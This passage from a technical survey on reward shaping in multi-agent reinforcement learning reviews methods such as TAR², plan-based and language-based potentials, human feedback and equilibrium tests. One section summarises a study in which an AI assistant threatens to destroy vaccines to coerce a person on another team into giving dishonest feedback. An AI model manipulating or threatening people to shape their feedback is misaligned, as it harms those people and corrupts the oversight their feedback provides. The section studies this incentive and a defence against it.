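Mannion and colleagues tested both methods on a beach with two objectives, which they weighted equally. The first was the value of each section, as before, and the second was an even mix of two types of tourist on each section. One type had more than twice as many tourists as the other. The researchers calculated all the Pareto-optimal outcomes in advance, so they could count how many the agents found in 50 runs.

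The table's last column gives the average hypervolume, which measures how much of the range of possible scores a run's best outcomes cover. The highest possible value was 3.347.

| Reward | Found with 50 tourists, out of 12 | Found with 100 tourists, out of 19 | Average hypervolume, 100 tourists |
|---|---|---|---|
| difference reward | 12 | 16 | 3.323 |
| team reward, potential for the middle section | 10 | 0 | 2.852 |
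| team reward, potential for an even spread | 1 | 0 | 1.967 |
| team reward | 0 | 0 | 2.158 |
| private reward | 0 | 0 | 1.939 |

Difference rewards clearly performed best, especially in the larger group. The potential for the middle section gave most tourists a useful hint about which section to sacrifice. It greatly improved on the plain team reward, even where it produced no exactly optimal outcome. The potential for an even spread made the larger group do worse than with no potential.

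These counts include any outcome that occurred during training, so they show that the agents encountered good compromises, but not that the agents settled on them. The episodes also had only one step, so the test doesn't cover cases like the gate, where difference rewards can change the best plan.

The power station task was longer, with 24 hourly decisions per episode. The agents had to limit fuel costs, emissions and violations of the tenth generator's limits. Over 50 runs, difference rewards gave significantly lower costs and emissions than the team reward, with or without a potential that favoured high output. Adding that potential to the team reward improved results, while adding one that favoured low output made both costs and emissions worse. An older evolutionary search method still had costs 4.2% lower and emissions 6.8% lower than the agents with difference rewards.

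### Spreading a final reward over time and agents

When a team receives a single reward at the end of an episode, for example after winning a battle, the designer has to divide the credit among time steps as well as agents. TAR² (temporal-agent reward redistribution) trains a neural network to divide it both ways. *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, and *TAR²* (Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues, 2025) developed it further.

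If R is the final team reward, agent i receives the following at step t:

rᵢ,ₜ = (agent i's weight at step t) × (weight of step t) × R

The step weights add up to 1 over the episode, and the agent weights add up to 1 at each step. Suppose two agents earn a team reward of 10 in two steps. The step weights are 0.3 and 0.7, and agent 1's weights are 0.5 and then 0.8. Agent 1 receives 0.5 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.5 and then 0.8 × 0.7 × 10 = 5.6. Agent 2 receives 1.5 and then 1.4, so the four rewards add up to 10.

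The network learns to predict a reward for each agent at each step, so that the predictions add up to the team's actual reward. It estimates how much each agent adds to different subsets of the team. The 2025 version also takes the end of the episode into account and learns to predict each agent's actions, which helps it track which agent did what. The program then rescales the network's predictions into weights.

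Kapoor and colleagues claim that any policy optimal under the redistributed rewards is also optimal in the original task. Their proof treats the redistributed rewards as potential-based shaping without discounting. Agent i's potential at step t is R times the sum of the agent's combined weights up to that step. In the example, agent 1's potential rises from 0 to 1.5 and then to 7.1, and each increase equals the reward the agent receives.

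But this is not a valid potential, because it depends on the final reward. The same position in the middle of a football match has one potential if the team later scores and another if it doesn't. The potential is also not zero at the end of the episode, when agent 1 keeps a potential of 7.1, its share of the team reward. Setting the final potential to 0 would restore the guarantee, but agent 1 would then lose all 7.1 points on the last step.

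An agent can therefore gain by increasing its share at the team's expense. Suppose agent 1 can pass, which gives the team a reward of 10 and agent 1 a 20% share, or shoot, which gives the team a reward of 9 and agent 1 a 50% share. Under the redistributed rewards, agent 1 gets 2 for passing and 4.5 for shooting. The reward in the theorem is the sum of this amount and the team reward, which is 12 for passing and 13.5 for shooting. Agent 1 prefers to shoot in both cases, although passing is better for the team.

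The same example contradicts a second claim, that redistribution preserves the direction of each agent's policy gradient updates. The proof treats the agent's share as a constant, but the share varies between episodes. If agent 1 passes more often, the expected team reward rises but agent 1's redistributed reward falls, so updates based on the two rewards point in opposite directions.

In *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a revised version of the work, Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues criticize methods whose guarantees depend on how accurately a model predicts the team reward. TAR² avoids that weakness because its rescaled weights always divide up exactly the right total. However, a correct team total doesn't ensure that each agent ranks its own actions correctly. It would if each agent's share were fixed and there were no discounting.

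The experimental results are better than the theory. In the 2024 study's simulated battle between five trained marines and six enemies, TAR² did better than the other redistribution methods but worse than the environment's own detailed reward, which gave agents immediate credit for damaging and killing enemies.

In the 2025 study, TAR² had the highest final returns of the redistribution methods in all three battles and all three football exercises. In football, it matched or beat hand-designed rewards that arrived at every step. Learning became slower or less stable when Kapoor and colleagues removed the action prediction, the information about the end of the episode, or the rescaling of the weights.

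These results show that the learned shares were useful in the six tasks, but not whether the best policies stayed the same, because nobody knows the best policies for these games. One of the competing methods spread the team reward evenly over steps and agents, much like the weakest method in the SAM tests. Without discounting, an even split preserves each agent's ranking of its policies, but the agents trained this way stopped improving early.

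## Obtaining the hint from people, plans, language and images

Most of the hints so far have been formulas that a designer wrote by hand, such as the distance to a landmark. People often have knowledge that is hard to write as a formula, such as a plan, an idea of what good play looks like, or a complaint about what the agents just did. The methods below that use plans and images turn them into potentials, which leave the equilibria unchanged. Those that use comments, rules and comparisons produce other kinds of reward, with weaker guarantees or none.

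### Plans for several agents

A person who knows the main steps of a task can leave the details to the agents. *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2016) used STRIPS, a planning language that describes each action by its preconditions and effects. The person describes actions such as moving to a room or taking a flag, and a planner finds a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The agents then learn the individual movements.

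The potential rises with each step of the plan:

Φ(s) = ω × (number of the current step in the plan)

The scaling factor ω is the highest possible reward divided by the number of steps. With a reward of 600 and a nine-step plan, ω is about 67, so the state at step 4 has a potential of about 267. An agent that leaves the plan keeps the potential of the last planned state it visited, so exploring elsewhere brings little penalty. The potential therefore depends on the agent's history as well as its position, but it still cancels along the path, and the equilibria stay the same when the potential at the goal is 0.

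Two agents had to collect six flags from a set of rooms and then go to a goal. Each saw only its own position and the flags it had collected. Once both had reached the goal, each received 100 points for every flag the pair had collected. The discount factor of 0.99 reduced the value of later rewards, so six flags were worth about 363 points after 50 steps and 269 after 80.

With joint plans, a single planner assigned two flags to agent 1 and four to agent 2. With individual plans, each agent planned as if it were alone, so both plans included all six flags. Agents following these plans would conflict at the second flag.

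Over 30 runs, agents with joint plans consistently learned to collect all six flags and did better than all agents without them. With individual plans, agent 1 usually ignored its plan and went straight to the goal, while agent 2 collected all the flags. Agent 1 lost no shaping reward by doing this, because the total is the same on every path. The pair collected the flags later than agents with joint plans, so their discounted reward was lower, but they still did better than agents with no plan.

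Devlin and Kudenko tried several ways to reduce the conflict:

- **Competitive rewards.** Agent 1 began to collect flags, but the pair no longer collected all of them. Each agent followed its plan for two or three flags and then left, because it couldn't rely on the next flag still being there.
- **High initial Q-values.** Starting every estimate at 600 made the agents explore more, and some pairs learned to divide the flags well. The improvement for individual plans was not quite significant (p = 0.064). With 12 flags, training took so long that the researchers completed only one run.
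- **Shorter plans.** When each agent planned for four flags, the plans overlapped on only two. The agents learned faster, but choosing such plans requires some knowledge of what the other agent intends.

Adding a third agent also helped in a version with 12 flags. The new agent started in the middle, so each agent was clearly closest to some of the flags. Individual plans worked about as well as with two agents, while unshaped agents did worse. Conflicting plans therefore do the most harm when agents are about equally close to the same targets.

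### Sentences and images

Good football is hard to write as a sequence of steps, but a coach can describe it in a sentence. In *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a two-layer method to turn such sentences into potential functions.

The lower layer uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP converts an image and a text into two vectors, which point in similar directions if the text fits the image. The potential is the cosine of the angle between them:

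Φ(s) = cos(angle between image vector and sentence vector)

For the image, the program draws the match as a tactical diagram. Coloured circles mark the players and the ball, an outline shows the area each team covers, and lines connect players with the same role. The sentence might be "The blue team is performing a coordinated attack." The shaping reward is the usual difference of potentials, multiplied by a weight ρ of 0.5 in the main tests. If the score rises from 0.20 to 0.25 and γ is 0.995, the team receives about 0.024, compared with 1 for a goal.

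In the upper layer, a larger vision-language model chooses the sentence from seven options every 50 rounds of training, based on a replay of the last episode and the recent scores. The options cover the team's overall advantage, the ball's position, formation, dribbling, attack, defence and passing. In one example, the score for attack had levelled off, so the model chose formation next.

The invariance proof sets the final potential to 0, so a fixed sentence lowers every return by the potential of the first state. Changing the sentence between episodes is also safe, because each episode still has a single potential. However, the published pseudocode changes the sentence inside the loop over time steps and calculates both potentials with the current sentence. If the sentence changed in the middle of an episode, the potentials would no longer cancel unless the program stored the earlier value.

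Ma and colleagues tested the method in Google Research Football, where the team received a reward only for scoring. They built it on MAPPO, a version of PPO for groups of agents.

| Task | Learning players | Training steps | Win rate with the sentence potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 against 11, easy | 11 | about 28 million | highest at the end, but slower to rise than most others |
| 11 against 11, hard | 11 | about 28 million | clearly highest; the others levelled off at about 15 million steps |
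| Counterattack, easy and hard | 4 | 6.4 million | higher than MAPPO, especially in the hard version |

In the hard match, the unshaped teams learned to let one player dribble towards the goal while the others ran to the corners or edges of the pitch. The team with the sentence potential learned to pass and keep its formation.

One competing method used a potential based on real matches. The researchers divided the pitch into 21 × 15 zones and used data from the 2018 World Cup to calculate each zone's expected threat. This is the probability of scoring with a shot from the zone, or after passing the ball elsewhere:

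threat = P(shot) × P(goal from shot) + P(pass) × (average threat where the pass goes)

Expected threat estimates future success, much like the ideal potential described earlier, but it led to a lower win rate than the sentences did in both full matches. One likely reason is that it depends only on where the ball is, so it gives the other ten players no direct guidance about their positions.

The weight ρ also strongly affected learning. In the hard match, 0.5 worked better than 0.1, and a weight of 1 led to a low win rate. All three weights preserve the equilibria, so the theorem can't be used to choose between them. Teams trained with one fixed sentence developed a one-sided style, such as shooting often, while changing the sentence produced more balanced play.

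The paper plots win rates without stating the final figures, and the counterattack results come from a single random seed. Ma and colleagues judged whether the play was sensible from six match statistics and a description of one goal. Ratings from people who know football would be more direct evidence.

### Comments during training

A plan or sentence written in advance can miss the mistakes that agents actually make. In the method of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *M3HF*, people watch videos of the agents up to five times during training and comment in ordinary language. The commenters don't have to be experts. A language model, GPT-4o, works out which agent each comment concerns and chooses a template for a reward. For example, if a person wants the red chef to fetch the onion, the new reward is

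R = −(distance between the red chef and the onion)

Other templates reward an action, reward a particular state, or penalize delay.

The onion reward is not a difference of potentials. If the chef leaves the onion on a chopping board and fetches a plate three cells away, it loses up to 3 points per step until it returns. This gives the chef a reason to stay near the onion when the team needs the chef elsewhere. Using the negative distance as a potential would avoid this.

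The method gives each new reward a starting weight, multiplies the older weights by a decay factor, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the environment reward has a weight of 1, the reward from the first comment starts at 0.5, and the decay factor is 0.9. The total is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, so the rescaled weights are 0.64 and 0.36. After the agents train, the weight of the comment's reward rises by a small constant if their score on the original task has improved, and falls by the same amount otherwise.

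The published algorithm decays the environment reward like the others, and the oldest reward decays fastest. In this example, five comments would reduce the environment reward's weight to about 0.14 before any adjustment for performance. The effect depends on the size of the rewards, since delivering a correct salad is worth 200 points and most template rewards are much smaller.

Wang and colleagues argue that the benefits of useful comments add up and that bad comments can cause only a limited loss, but they do not claim that the equilibria stay the same. Their proof assumes that the agents learn a nearly optimal policy for each reward and that the program measures changes in the task score accurately. Even then, the limit on the loss is loose. With γ = 0.99 and a weight of 0.36, it is 2/(1 − 0.99) × 0.36, or 72 times the largest one-step difference between the comment's reward and the environment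 reward. By comparison, receiving 1 point at every step forever has a discounted value of 100.

The argument also assumes that a bad comment's weight eventually reaches zero. But the algorithm adjusts a comment's weight for performance only while that comment is the newest. If the adjustment is 0.1, a bad comment's weight falls from 0.36 to 0.26, and after that the weight only decays along with those of the other old rewards.

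The main tests used *Overcooked*, a game in which three agents chop vegetables, combine them on a plate and deliver a salad. M3HF learned faster and reached higher scores than three standard methods in three kitchens with two recipes. The table shows average returns for versions of M3HF in a divided kitchen with a three-vegetable salad.

| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| comments only at the start of training | 43.1 |
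| comments turned into rewards without being sorted by agent and template | 45.3 |
| sorted comments, without weight adjustment | 68.7 |
| full method | 102.7 |

Agents trained separately with PPO and no comments reached a return of 27.4. The best of three hand-written rewards for intermediate steps reached 94.9. In that comparison, the paper reports a return of 164.8 for the full method on the same task and doesn't explain the difference from 102.7. All these tests used only three random seeds, but the comparison between versions suggests that people help most when they can respond to what the agents have learned.

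To test bad feedback, Wang and his co-authors supplied a comment claiming that the agents had made their salads successfully and had nothing to improve. The agents performed only slightly worse than those without comments. This is a mild test because the comment contained no instruction. An instruction to stay away from the chopping boards would be a more severe test.

The researchers also replaced the person with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model from 2024. Its advice, such as to improve coordination, was vague and hard to turn into a reward, and it brought little benefit. Newer models may do better. In five-against-five football, human comments such as "agents should run into space" led to a higher win rate than the standard methods.

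### Rules taken from recorded games

*Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives each agent a reward for acting as a set of rules recommends. The paper calls these rules human expertise, but a program extracts them from recorded games using decision trees, which divide situations by a series of simple tests. The researchers then select the rules that match human knowledge. One rule for a StarCraft battle is that an agent should probably move if its health is below 15 or it cannot attack.

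Each rule assigns probabilities to the actions instead of naming a single one. An agent's individual reward is

rᵢ = −(distance between the rule's action distribution and the agent's)

The method first passes both distributions through a learned transformation. Without this transformation, if the rule gives an 80% chance of moving and a 20% chance of attacking, and the agent's chances are 10% and 90%, the distance between the distributions is √(0.7² + 0.7²) ≈ 0.99. The program adds a weighted average of the agents' individual rewards to the team reward, and each agent also learns from its own individual reward.

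This reward is not potential-based, and there is no proof that it preserves the equilibria. If a rule is wrong, the reward still penalizes an agent throughout training for ignoring it. The reward is also never positive, so it can encourage agents to end an episode early.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on StarCraft battles and a foraging game. In StarCraft, the rules made little difference when rewards were frequent, because most methods already won nearly every battle. When rewards were rare, the agents with rules did best on all four maps. Replacing the rules with random distributions worsened performance on both maps where this was tested, so the content of the rules mattered.

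On a map with four marines, agents trained with the rules followed them 85% of the time and needed an average of 21.6 steps per battle. Agents trained with QMIX, a standard method that combines the agents' value estimates into one for the team, followed the rules 71% of the time and needed 25.1 steps. On a map with two marines, agents trained with the rules followed them 90% of the time and needed 34.4 steps, compared with 82% and 34.9 steps for QMIX. The test did not measure whether people would prefer how the agents trained with the rules played.

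### Comparisons about one agent at a time

ARMS learns from rankings that come from the environment reward. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each agent its own teacher, because judging a whole team is hard when its members have different jobs. The teacher compares two short segments of behaviour and chooses the one in which that agent contributed more to the team.

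Their method, MAGPIE, learns a separate reward for each agent from these choices. It converts reward differences into preference probabilities using the same formula as ARMS. It then trains the team on the sum of the learned rewards, which replaces the environment reward entirely.

Mu and colleagues prove that, if the learned rewards match the teachers' preferences and seven assumptions hold, any joint policy that maximizes the sum is a Nash equilibrium of the true task. The most demanding assumption is that, with the other agents' policies fixed, a teacher prefers a change in one agent's behaviour exactly when it raises the whole team's expected return.

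This can fail in the locked-gate example from the previous section. A teacher who judges robot A by its own deliveries would prefer that it leave the gate locked, even though unlocking it for robot B would help the team more. To judge correctly, A's teacher has to predict what B will do, which brings back much of the difficulty that separate teachers were supposed to remove.

With a finite number of comparisons, the learned rewards contain errors. If each agent's learned reward is off by at most εᵣ, no agent can gain more than

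ε = 2nεᵣ/(1 − γ)

by changing its policy alone, where n is the number of agents. The gain is measured by the sum of the teachers' underlying rewards. With three agents, γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, this limit is 6 points.

Simple scoring programs, rather than people, acted as the teachers in the experiments, which covered three Particle World tasks and a simulated phone factory with three stages of production. MAGPIE performed about as well as QMIX trained on the true reward, though it did slightly worse when three agents had to cover three landmarks. Its results also stayed close to QMIX's on that task with up to six agents.

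Each teacher compared 300 pairs of segments in every feedback session, so a team of three agents needed 900 comparisons per session. That is easy for a program but a lot of work for people. MAGPIE also outperformed two methods that learn from judgements of the whole team. In that test, however, the researchers chose the team judgement at random whenever the individual teachers disagreed, to imitate an overloaded human judge. This put the competing methods at a disadvantage.

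### Feedback that changes and people who disagree

Human trainers are less consistent than scoring programs. They often judge an agent against its usual behaviour, so they may praise an action early in training and criticise the same action later. For example, if an action has an expected return of 6, a trainer might give it +2 when the agent's usual return is 4, and −2 once that has risen to 8. A program that treats this feedback as a fixed reward would get contradictory information about the action, even though the task hasn't changed.

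Bahrpeyma therefore treats such feedback as closer to an advantage, which is the value of an action minus the value of the agent's usual behaviour. The COACH method uses feedback this way to adjust the policy directly, and it converges under this interpretation. TAMER, an earlier method from 2009, instead predicts the person's feedback and chooses the action with the highest prediction, without using a task reward.

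With several agents, the trainer's standard for one agent may also depend on how the others perform. If one robot improves, a trainer may start to criticize another whose behaviour hasn't changed. M3HF reduces the weight of comments as they age, which partly deals with outdated ones but also weakens those that are still right.

Disagreement between people is a different problem, because each person may be consistent. Suppose one manager always prefers the delivery robots to hurry and another always prefers them to go slowly. If a program fits one reward to both sets of comparisons, each speed wins half the time, so the program learns that speed doesn't matter, which neither manager believes.

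*LEMUR* (2026) describes a method that keeps a separate reward model for each source of feedback and trains one agent to balance them. Its tests include a simulated cheetah that learns from real human feedback. Separate models make it possible to see where the sources disagree, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each person's wishes.

MAGPIE makes this decision implicitly when it adds up the teachers' rewards. Under its formula, preferring one segment 73% of the time implies a reward difference of 1, while preferring it 95% of the time implies about 2.9. The more consistent teacher can therefore have nearly three times as much influence, even if both teachers care equally about the result. Putting the learned rewards on a common scale before adding them would reduce this effect.

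### Agents that influence the people they learn from

An agent may also gain by changing the feedback itself. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) point out in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* that, with several agents, the feedback it changes may be meant for another agent. If one assistant learns its goal from a person, a second assistant can change the first one's behaviour by pressuring that person.

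Their example has two teams, each made up of a person and an AI assistant. The assistants produce two types of vaccine, and each person has a preference θ between 0 and 1. If N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of each type, a team's reward is

R = θN₁ + (1 − θ)N₂

Each person first says which type of vaccine they prefer. The assistants don't know θ and have to infer it from these answers. They then make either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each. One assistant, the manipulator, can threaten to destroy all the vaccines. The person on the other team does best by giving in, so their own assistant learns from a dishonest answer.

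Ward and colleagues propose a shared value prior, a built-in assumption that different people want similar things. In the example, the manipulator assumes that the two values of θ differ by no more than 1/18. This number follows from the rewards. Making 50 of each type is worth 50 to everyone, while making 90 of the first type is worth 90θ and making 90 of the second is worth 90(1 − θ), so the even split is best if θ is between 4/9 and 5/9, or within 1/18 of 1/2.

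If the two people honestly name different types, one θ is above 1/2 and the other is below it. Since the values differ by at most 1/18, both must be between 4/9 and 5/9, so the even split is best for both teams. The manipulator can therefore learn from the other person's honest answer which production plan suits its own team, and would lose that information by making a threat.

Ward and his co-authors give a worked example without training any agents, and they list several weaknesses. Honest answers become less valuable as the manipulator grows more certain of its goal. Controlling another person's answer may be worth more than learning from it, and some forms of manipulation also reveal information. The assumption may be false, which could cause coordination to fail. It could also encourage an assistant to interrogate people for information about its reward.

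Potential-based shaping removes one reason to manipulate people. If an agent persuades someone to raise the potential of its current state, it gains nothing overall, because it later loses the extra shaping reward. But the agent can still benefit if the false hint changes what another agent does and so raises its own environment reward. When learned preferences replace the environment reward, as in MAGPIE, this protection does not apply.

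### Choosing a source

The table compares the effort each source requires with the guarantee it provides.

| Source of the hint | Human effort | Form of the reward | Guarantee kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | describe the actions and goal; coordinate the plans if possible | difference of potentials for each agent | same equilibria |
| Sentences and images | write the sentences and design the diagram | difference of potentials shared by the team | same equilibria if the sentence changes only between episodes |
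| Comments | watch videos and comment up to five times | weighted sum of the environment reward and templates | none on equilibria; a loose limit on losses under strong assumptions |
| Rules from recorded games | select the rules | penalty for acting differently from the rules | none |
| Comparisons about single agents | compare many pairs of segments for every agent | sum of learned rewards, replacing the environment reward | Nash equilibrium of the true task, if every teacher's judgement matches the team's return |

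## Testing whether the shaping helps and does no harm

The quickest checks should come first. Arithmetic on a few logged episodes takes minutes and finds most coding errors, while comparing trained teams can take days of computing. A program with a wrong final potential still trains without warning, and every later test that relies on its results would be misleading.

### Checking the code

Take an episode of three steps with γ = 0.9. The first three states have potentials of 2, 4 and 8, and the last is terminal, so its potential is 0. The shaping rewards should be

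0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6, 0.9 × 8 − 4 = 3.2, 0.9 × 0 − 8 = −8

and their discounted sum should be 1.6 + 0.9 × 3.2 + 0.81 × (−8) = −2, which is minus the starting potential. If the program gives the last state a potential of 10, the last shaping reward becomes 1 and the sum becomes 5.29. The error of 7.29 is the leftover potential, 0.9³ × 10. Other mistakes also change the sum for this episode:

| Mistake in the program | Shaping rewards | Discounted sum |
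|---|---|---|
| none | 1.6, 3.2, −8 | −2 |
| final potential of 10 | 1.6, 3.2, 1 | 5.29 |
| no shaping reward on the last step | 1.6, 3.2, 0 | 4.48 |
| γ missing from the shaping formula | 2, 4, −8 | −0.88 |
| second potential rises from 4 to 5 during the visit, and the program subtracts 5 | 1.6, 2.2, −8 | −2.9 |

This check can use untrained agents taking random actions. Every episode from the same starting state should give the same sum, whether it ends in success, failure or a time limit. If the software bootstraps at a time limit, however, the sum should include the discounted final potential. The rewards are best logged where the learning algorithm receives them, because replay and normalization can break the cancellation after the shaping function has run. Bahrpeyma points out that when an algorithm adds up the rewards of several steps before each update, each step must keep its own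 matching pair of potentials.

Plain bonuses have no correct total to compare with, so the designer has to look for loops that an agent can repeat to collect more bonuses, as in the bicycle example from the first section. Bahrpeyma recommends these tests for reward programs written by language models, although a search can miss such a loop.

A correct sum doesn't show that the hint is useful. The potentials 2, 4 and 8 could lead a robot to the wrong door and still add up to −2.

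### Comparing trained agents

The next step is to train agents with and without shaping and score both groups on the environment reward alone. Both groups need the same amount of training and similar tuning effort. If the hint changes during training, Bahrpeyma also recommends comparing it with the best fixed potential and with a version whose updates have stopped. These comparisons help show whether a good result comes from the hint's changes or only from its content. He also advises trying a deliberately misleading hint before claiming that a method tolerates bad advice.

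Even the environment reward can hide a failure, as it did with the ARMS agents that stepped back and forth, so the designer should count the outcomes that matter, such as parcels delivered, in every run. Abboud and Gal counted targets reached for only one policy per setting, the one with the median reward, so their counts don't show how much the runs varied.

A trained team's score depends partly on chance, because the test episodes may have easy starting positions or the training run itself may have been lucky. Running more test episodes reduces only the effect of starting positions. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes a way to choose how many episodes to run for a task in which returns cluster around two values. The researchers scored successive versions of several agents on 100 fixed starting conditions, then checked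 how many of these they needed to distinguish typical improvements from chance at the 5% level, and found that 50 were enough. Another task may need a different number, but the same procedure would find it.

Lucky training runs can have a much larger effect. In an Overcooked test in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, the highest average return of any method was 4.77, over 25 runs. One of those runs reached 117, and the other 24 averaged about 0.1. The median return was zero for every method.

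An average can also hide which equilibrium the agents learned. In the coordination game, 20 pairs average 9 if they all take the safe branch, but also if 19 pairs match and one mismatches, since (19 × 10 − 10)/20 = 9. The designer should decide before training which outcome counts as a success, and report how many runs ended in each outcome.

Comparing these counts takes many runs. If 4 of 10 unshaped runs and 7 of 10 shaped runs succeed, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 17–69% and 40–89%, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In the same paper's stag hunt, with 100 runs per method, the intervals for success rates of 27% and 42% still overlapped slightly, at 19–36% and 33–52%.

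### Retraining one agent

To test whether the agents have reached an equilibrium, the designer freezes all of them except one and trains that one again. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) explains that fixing the other policies leaves a single-agent problem, so ordinary reinforcement learning can search for a best response. The result for agent i is

gainᵢ = Vᵢ(new policy, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(old policy, π₋ᵢ)

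with both returns measured in environment reward. The designer then repeats the test for the other agents. At an exact equilibrium, no agent can gain anything.

The test can wrongly report an equilibrium if the agent retrains with the shaping bonuses. With Devlin and Kudenko's plain bonuses, pairs learned to mismatch, which has an environment reward of −10. If one agent retrains on the environment reward, it learns to match its partner and gains 20 points. If it retrains with the bonuses, it has no reason to change, because matching would earn 20 instead of 30.

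*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applied this test to Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. A new agent learned to play against two frozen copies of Solly. It won about 1 unit per round when the copies had only 10,000 training steps, but about 0.25 when they had trained longer. Longer training made Solly harder to exploit, but the agent's remaining gain shows that Solly had not reached an equilibrium.

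A small gain is weaker evidence than a large one. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) notes that the retrained policy is rarely an exact best response, so the measured gain is only a lower bound. The designer should at least check that retraining has levelled off, as *Population-size-Aware Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Games* (2023) did. Incomplete retraining is a particular concern with shaping, because people add shaping when the environment reward alone is too rare to learn from, and the retrained agent faces the same difficulty. The agent can train with a potential that has passed the numerical check, since this leaves its best responses unchanged, as long as the final score excludes the shaping.

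A team can also pass the test but do worse than it could, as when a pair settles on the safe branch of the coordination game. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) describes a more extreme case, in which all agents play prearranged moves and unite against anyone who deviates. Such agents would be hard to exploit even if they were not good at the game.

Retraining every agent in a large group may take too much compute. Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL*, trained populations of up to 1,000 agents and describe retraining only a small subset to look for profitable deviations. Finding one shows that the group is not in equilibrium, but finding none in the subset does not prove that it is.

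### Removing the shaping

The designer can also switch the shaping off and let all the agents continue learning. If their behaviour stays the same, it doesn't depend on the extra reward. The learning rate and exploration must be high enough for the agents to change, because agents that have almost stopped learning will keep even a poor policy.

Switching off the shaping can cause a false alarm, because the agents' value estimates still belong to the shaped task. Suppose a pair in the coordination game has learned to match with potentials of 5 in s1, 10 in s2 and 15 in s4. With γ = 1, agent 1's shaped values in s1 are 10 − 5 = 5 for entering s2 and 9 − 5 = 4 for the safe branch. Its best value in s2 is 10 − 10 = 0. If the program stops adding F without correcting these estimates, the next step into s2 brings no reward and leads to a state valued at 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate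 for entering s2 falls from 5 to 2.5. This is below the safe branch's 4, so agent 1 takes the safe branch even though matching is still an equilibrium.

With a Q-table, the designer can fix this by adding Φ(s) to every entry for state s when the shaping stops. Agent 1's values in s1 then become 10 and 9, which are correct for the original game. If the critic is a neural network, the designer can hold the policies fixed while the critic learns the new values.

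The stag hunt experiments mentioned above also tested removing the steering correction partway through training. Over 80 runs per method, 42.5% ended in cooperation with this schedule, compared with 41.25% when the correction stayed on and 31.25% with no correction at all. In Overcooked, however, none of the 25 runs that removed it at a fixed time learned the task. According to *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, the agents had not reliably reached a good basin by then. It is safer to remove the correction only after the desired behaviour has been steady for some time.

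### Measuring and repairing incentives

The tests so far require trained agents, but some bad incentives are visible in the reward itself. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) measure which actions a reward program favours and which agent it rewards. A language model then uses the measurements to repair the program.

The main task is a version of Overcooked called Forced Coordination. A counter separates two chefs, so one has to pass ingredients and dishes to the other. A delivered soup earns 20 points if it contains three onions, but the chefs can start cooking with fewer. The game's built-in shaping gives the chef who performs the action 3 points for putting an ingredient in a pot, 3 for a useful dish pickup and 5 for picking up cooked soup. It gives the 5 points even for a soup that earns nothing when delivered. Agents trained with this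 shaping delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes. None contained three onions, and 386 contained only one.

A reward program in this method has up to 12 named terms. Each agent trains on an equal share of the task reward plus its own shaping reward, which the program limits to between −8 and 8 in Overcooked. The search then proceeds as follows:

1. A fixed diagnostic module replays recorded situations twice, once with a chef using the object in front of it and once with both chefs staying still. The difference in that chef's reward shows whether the program encourages the action. The researchers decide beforehand which actions it should encourage, such as starting a complete recipe.
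2. The language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, compares these measurements with training records, identifies a mismatch and rewrites the terms responsible. It can test a draft in short training runs.
3. The program trains agents fully with each finished candidate. The candidate with the highest task return becomes the starting point for the next round.
4. After two rounds of two candidates, the best one gets a second full run. It replaces the initial reward only if its average task return over both runs is higher.

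The table shows the main steps of the repair. The middle columns give the reward for an invalid action minus the reward for staying still.

| Reward program | Starting an invalid soup | Picking up an invalid soup | Task return in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| built-in shaping | 0 | +5 | 2.0 |
| penalties for both actions | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| shared credit for placing ingredients | −0.5 | +0.01 | 110.7 |
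| pickup corrected, and supplier credited for valid soups | −0.5 | −0.01 | 128.7 |

The penalties stopped the chefs from making bad soup but didn't teach them to make good soup. The large improvement came with a version that shared the credit for placing ingredients and added a small penalty for holding a dish too early.

A separate test isolated the effect of sharing the shaping reward between agents. In the final program, each ingredient placed in a pot earned the cook 4.5 points and the supplier 1.5. When the researchers gave all 6 points to the cook, which left the team's total shaping for any given action unchanged, the supplier almost stopped passing ingredients, and the average task return fell by 67.7 points to 0.4. This effect occurs only when each agent learns from its own reward, because an algorithm that uses the team's total receives the same reward for the same action in both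 versions.

Urgun and Gungor also tested Asymmetric Advantages, an Overcooked layout with two separate kitchens that share two pots, and a foraging game in which two agents must collect each item together. In foraging, the module checks whether a reward brings the agents closer to a common target. Suppose agent 1 is 2 steps from item A and 6 from item B, while agent 2 is 9 steps from A and 5 from B. The pair can reach B sooner, but a reward for approaching the nearest item sends agent 1 to A. The hand-written reward had this fault, and the repaired one slightly penalized such moves.

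The table gives average task returns over five new training runs. The Eureka-style method shows training statistics to the language model but gives it no tools to investigate on its own.

| Training reward | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages | Foraging (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| task reward only | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| hand-written shaping | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.66 |
| Eureka-style method | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.74 |
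| language model with tools, no incentive measurements | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.75 |
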